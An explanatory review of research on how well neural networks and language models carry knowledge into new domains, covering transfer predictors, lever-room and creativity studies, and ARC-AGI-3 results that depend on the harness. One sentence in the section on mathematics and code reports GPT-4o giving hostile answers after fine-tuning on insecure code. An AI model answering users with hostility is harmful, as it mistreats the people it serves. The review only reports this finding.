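| Predictor | Llama 3 8B, amount varied | Mistral NeMo 12B, amount varied | Llama 3 8B, solutions varied | Mistral NeMo 12B, solutions varied |
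|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3, out of these comparisons because its final results were similar whatever the fine-tuning, which left little to predict. The transfer measured is also narrow, because the models were tested on the same seven sets of mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning.

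None of the predictors in these two studies involves looking inside a model. Held-out loss and Pass@64 are finer measures of performance in the source domain, and they predict transfer much better than plain accuracy does. Probes and other tests of understanding should therefore have to outperform the best easy-to-compute measure of performance, not just the most common one.

### A protocol for one model

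The Manhattan model trained on shortest routes almost always makes a legal next turn, and there are three competing explanations. It may have learned which turns usually follow one another (surface features). It may have learned that much of Manhattan is a regular grid, so that reaching an address means covering a certain number of blocks in each direction (shared structure). Or it may have a map of the streets and track its position on it (a generative model).

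The tester next chooses targets on which the accounts disagree. New pairs of addresses are a poor choice, as the table shows.

| Target | Turn patterns | Grid | Street map |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs of addresses | Mostly succeeds | Mostly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Random detours | Fails after a detour | Recovers where the streets are regular | Recovers everywhere |
| One avenue closed, after fine-tuning on a few routes around it | Avoids it on similar trips only | Avoids it on similar trips only | Avoids it on all trips |
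| Another city with a regular grid | Saves no training data | Saves much training data | Saves little training data |

The forecasts should be numerical wherever possible. For example, if a single detour makes a route fail, only $0.9^{40}$, or 1.5%, of 40-turn routes should succeed when 10% of turns are replaced (shorter routes would succeed more often), whereas a model with an accurate map should stay near 100%. But the detour results for this model are already public, so a forecast that matched them would be weak support. The closed avenue and the second city would be stronger tests, provided that the tester writes down the forecasts first.

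Baselines must also be fixed in advance. For the second city, one baseline is a network of the same design trained there from scratch on the same routes. Another is a network pretrained on an artificial city with randomly connected streets, which would get any general benefit of pretraining without learning about grids. Both need as much tuning as the model under test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods tested across seven datasets. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. The tester should set that rule beforehand, and it should not use the target test results.

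Information about the target domain can also leak into the model before the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization ignores pretrained weights, which may already carry such information, and covers only one target domain. In this example, the tester should confirm that the pretraining data contained no routes from the second city, and should add a third city.

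Evaluating a test of understanding, such as the compression score, requires many models. The tester could train thirty models with different settings but similar source accuracy, then rank them by compression score before trying any target. The score is useful if its ranking matches the target results better than rankings by source accuracy, held-out loss or training settings do, including for models whose settings weren't used to fit the predictors.

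A single model's results may support different accounts on different targets. If the model avoids the closed avenue on every trip but needs as much data as an untrained network to learn the second city, it has probably learned a map of Manhattan but nothing general about grids.

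## How well do current language models carry knowledge into new domains?

The Manhattan model trained only on routes through one borough, so its source domain is easy to identify. Large language models train on so much text that almost any familiar task may belong to their source domain. To test transfer to a new domain, researchers therefore have to invent one or ask for combinations of ideas that few people are likely to have written down.

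### A locked room with seven levers

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in a simulated room with a locked door and seven levers. Each attempt allows two lever movements and one try at the door. Three combinations open the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all.

Only four of the levers matter. In a common-cause room, one lever releases three others, and any of those three unlocks the door. In a common-effect room, any of three levers releases the fourth, which unlocks the door. A new room can keep the same pattern while the levers change position and colour, so the pattern is the structure the rooms share.

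In a single room described in text, the models did about as well as people or better. Gemini found all three combinations every time, while only 65% of people did so within 30 attempts. Xiang and colleagues then gave the models the three combinations from an earlier room with the same pattern. The human results come from *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018), in which people played earlier rooms themselves.

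| | Average attempts, no earlier room | Average attempts, after an earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10.5% |

Gemini was the only model whose overall improvement was statistically significant, and its improvement came later than people's. People with earlier experience found their first combination in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, while no model found its first combination significantly faster. But Gemini found its second combination in 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, and DeepSeek found its second in 5.6 instead of 7.5. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people apply a known structure as soon as they enter a new room, whereas models first need some experience of that room, a difference they call a qualitative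 gap.

The comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion. People in the transfer groups had played six simpler rooms, while the models had read three lines of text. In people's rooms, the levers that mattered were always grey and the others white, so practised players could ignore the white ones. Someone trying random pairs of seven levers, without repeats, would need about 11 attempts to find a first combination, but only about 3 if they knew which four levers mattered. The models read solutions that identified levers by position, and the colours could change between rooms. Some of people's head start may therefore have come from colour, a surface feature.

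People also use the pattern. Edmonds and colleagues found that people who had practised on common-cause rooms did better in a harder common-cause room than those who had practised on common-effect rooms, and the reverse was true in a harder common-effect room. Both groups had equal practice with the controls and the grey levers, so the pattern must have helped. But the result is based on the attempts for all the combinations, so it doesn't show that the pattern helped with the first combination.

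There is also reason to expect the pattern to help late, because knowing that the three combinations share a lever doesn't tell a player which lever it is. Once the player has found one combination, the pattern shows which lever to keep and which to replace. Gemini's 1.1 attempts are close to the best possible score for someone who reasons this way. This favours the shared-structure account, but it isn't evidence of what Gemini had learned in training, because the prompt gave it the structure.

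Xiang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better in common-cause rooms, while Claude succeeded more often in common-effect rooms. They take this as a sign of biases from training text, because people did equally well in both. But Edmonds and colleagues found that people needed more attempts in common-effect rooms, both in the last of five practice rooms and in the transfer test.

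Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, built a program that combined both kinds of knowledge. It learned which colours and positions went with levers that moved, and separately learned which causal pattern the rooms followed. Its performance showed trends similar to people's, while standard reinforcement-learning agents transferred poorly. Because its designers supplied the possible patterns, the result shows that such knowledge is useful, but not that a network will discover it.

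### A car inspired by a pickle

People came out shallower than language models in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 140 people and seven language models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, invented features for ten everyday products. Half the people had to borrow a property from an unrelated source, such as a cactus for a backpack, while the other half started from something the product's users might need. The models did both tasks. About a thousand other people then rated the ideas.

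Borrowing from another domain raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. It made little difference to the models' ideas, which raters already found more original than people's. However, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 benefited when the source domain was especially far from the product.

People and models also borrowed different things. Asked to design a car inspired by a pickle, many people proposed bumpy green paint, while a model proposed tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches and prevent corrosion. The study's first author scored all 1,400 cross-domain ideas by hand, from 1 for copying only an appearance to 5 for copying only a mechanism or principle. People's ideas clustered near the low end and the models' near the high end.

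The main comparison therefore depends on one person's judgement, and some ideas are hard to classify. For example, Liu and colleagues count a backpack with a thorny texture to deter thieves as surface transfer, though it copies what a cactus's spines do as well as how the cactus looks. They also scored the ideas without relying on the coder, using published ratings of how strongly words evoke senses and movement. People's ideas scored slightly higher than the models' in the cross-domain task (3.11 against 3.07) and lower when there was no source to borrow from (3.02 against 3.08). The direction fits the hand coding, but the differences are tiny.

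The models' preference for mechanisms also depends on the instructions. When Liu and colleagues told several models to answer like a lazy person, the models gave shorter ideas but still mostly borrowed mechanisms. When told to answer like an artist who notices appearances, the models gave ideas that included pickle-green cars. So the experiment measures what people and models borrow by default, which may differ from what they can borrow.

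The two studies test different steps of transfer, so their results don't conflict. In the invention task, the source and the product are both familiar, the model is told to connect them, and many answers are acceptable. In the locked-room task, the player has to find out what each lever does, and most combinations fail. A model can know from its training text how a cactus collects water and still be unable to tell which of seven unfamiliar levers corresponds to the one in the previous room.

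A high score for structure also does not show that a model worked out the analogy itself. Engineers look to plants and animals for ideas, and a model may have read about a water-collecting surface modelled on a cactus. The result is compatible with both the shared-structure account and recall of an analogy that someone else made. Testing invented sources, whose mechanisms appear only in the prompt, would help to distinguish these explanations.

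### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) question the assumption, often made in comparisons like these, that people reason from structure and that any sensitivity to wording is a defect of models. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, since it isn't on the stove.

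People were right 71% of the time overall, but details that shouldn't matter had large effects. They were right 79% of the time when there was coffee on the table and less than 1% of the time when there was stew. They were also better at working out where Milwaukee was than where a painting was after someone turned around, although turning around doesn't change whether either is to the north.

The models tended to have trouble with the same kinds of problem as people. Across categories of problem and ways of asking, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the preferences of Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best. A second group of people often repeated the same mistakes when they saw a problem again, so people's errors weren't just lapses of attention.

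Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They changed a relation in a scenario, such as "north" to "south", or a detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and replaced one attention head's activity on the original scenario with its activity on the altered one. Some heads mainly affected the answer through the relation, and others through the details. Switching off the detail-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

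So the models contained both kinds of mechanism, as the arithmetic networks did, and they resembled people mainly because of the one tied to details. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, and that this often works well because the details of a real situation usually matter.

The evidence is stronger for models than for people, whose mechanisms the researchers couldn't alter. In the stew result, people may have misread the question rather than failed to understand heat. If they had been confused and guessing, about half should have answered correctly. Nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer, perhaps because they assumed that a story wouldn't mention a stove unless it heated the food.

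The strongest models also resembled people less, because they avoided many errors that people made. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't inspect these models' mechanisms and leave open whether the models use abstract world models. The findings favour the surface account for part of what the smaller models do, but don't support treating human reasoning as the standard for deep understanding.

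### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The system has a few possible actions but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to explore, work out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes several precautions against shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than separate solutions to both. This check is close to Freeborn's compression test, used here to remove shared structure. The designers also required that a program acting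 at random for a million steps fail every level after the introductory one.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people who completed the same level, so it is more like the number of target examples needed to learn a task than like zero-shot accuracy. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

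In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model each frame, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. Developers have released newer models since, including Claude Fable 5.2, so 62.7% may not remain the record for long.

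### What does the score belong to?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, as OpenAI's own products do.

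OpenAI had already shown that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how much of its earlier work it could still see. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped the record of its oldest moves too, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

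Astra's score depended more on memory than on how much it reasoned before each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score at any setting.

| System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning preserved and condensed | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% |
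| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, high effort | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, no reasoning effort | Semi-private | 96.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with a memory system and 62.7% with its memory restricted to written notes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

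Astra's Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, while its other score is more useful for judging whether OpenAI's product can learn a new game. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings may make comparisons less equal but are acceptable to him if companies report the settings and the cost.

A harness can also supply the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a harness whose builders put in as much of their own intelligence as they could. A general-purpose harness with memory and tools for running code scored 5.2%. The 95.3% is mostly evidence of what the builders understood. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, preserves what the model has worked out and, as ARC Prize describes it, adds nothing about the games.

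### Does skill in mathematics or code carry over?

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the reasoning of current models is tied to particular domains. It claims that they do well where they have enough background knowledge and where a program can check answers exactly during training, as in mathematics and code. Human reasoning, it says, isn't bound to domain knowledge. The contrast may be less sharp than that, given the physics novices who grouped problems by their objects and the people who thought the stew would get warmer.

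GPT-5.6 Sol's skill in mathematics did not bring comparable skill at learning simple puzzle games. According to OpenAI, the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on the games. Much of that failure came from the harness, which limited the model's memory, but with its memory restored Sol still scored 38.3%, below the estimated human average. Its skill in mathematics may have helped, but we can't tell, because Sol's training covered far more than mathematics and there is no score from an otherwise identical model trained on less mathematics.

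Training on code can change a model's behavior elsewhere, as when GPT-4o gave hostile answers after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers. Reinforcement learning might disturb other abilities less, because it rewards the model's own successful attempts and so puts less pressure on the model to copy someone else's style along with the method. Comparing Sol with GPT-4o can't test this, because the two cases differ in almost everything else as well as the training method. A better test would train copies of one model on the same problems, one with each method, and compare them on other subjects with a copy that got neither kind of training.

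### What did Astra bring to the games?

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It now says that once a frontier model learns how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

Astra's notes on the Standard harness suggest how it played. It recorded where objects were, what the controls did, and the order of its planned moves. One note listed which coloured mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for fighting guards and for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

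These describe a state and how actions change it, as the generative-model account requires. But Astra built them from experience of the new game, so the models of the games themselves did not transfer. Its training instead gave it some ability to build such models quickly.

That ability may depend on parts that different games share, such as mazes, switches and moving enemies. A system that had practised on enough similar games would recognise these parts in a new game, even if the game as a whole was different. The Decoder suggests that targeted training may explain the earlier jump by Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. ARC Prize believes that heavy training on similar tasks had already made its two previous benchmarks easier, whether or not developers intended it. If something similar happened with the games, Astra's score would still reflect real transfer, but between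 closer domains than the benchmark's designers intended.

As with a successful probe, the notes don't prove that Astra used the information they contained. Researchers could test this by changing a note, for example, moving an object's recorded position by a few cells. If Astra then planned its route around the false position, it would be using the note to play. If it ignored the change, it might have tracked the object directly from the grid or played without tracking it at all.
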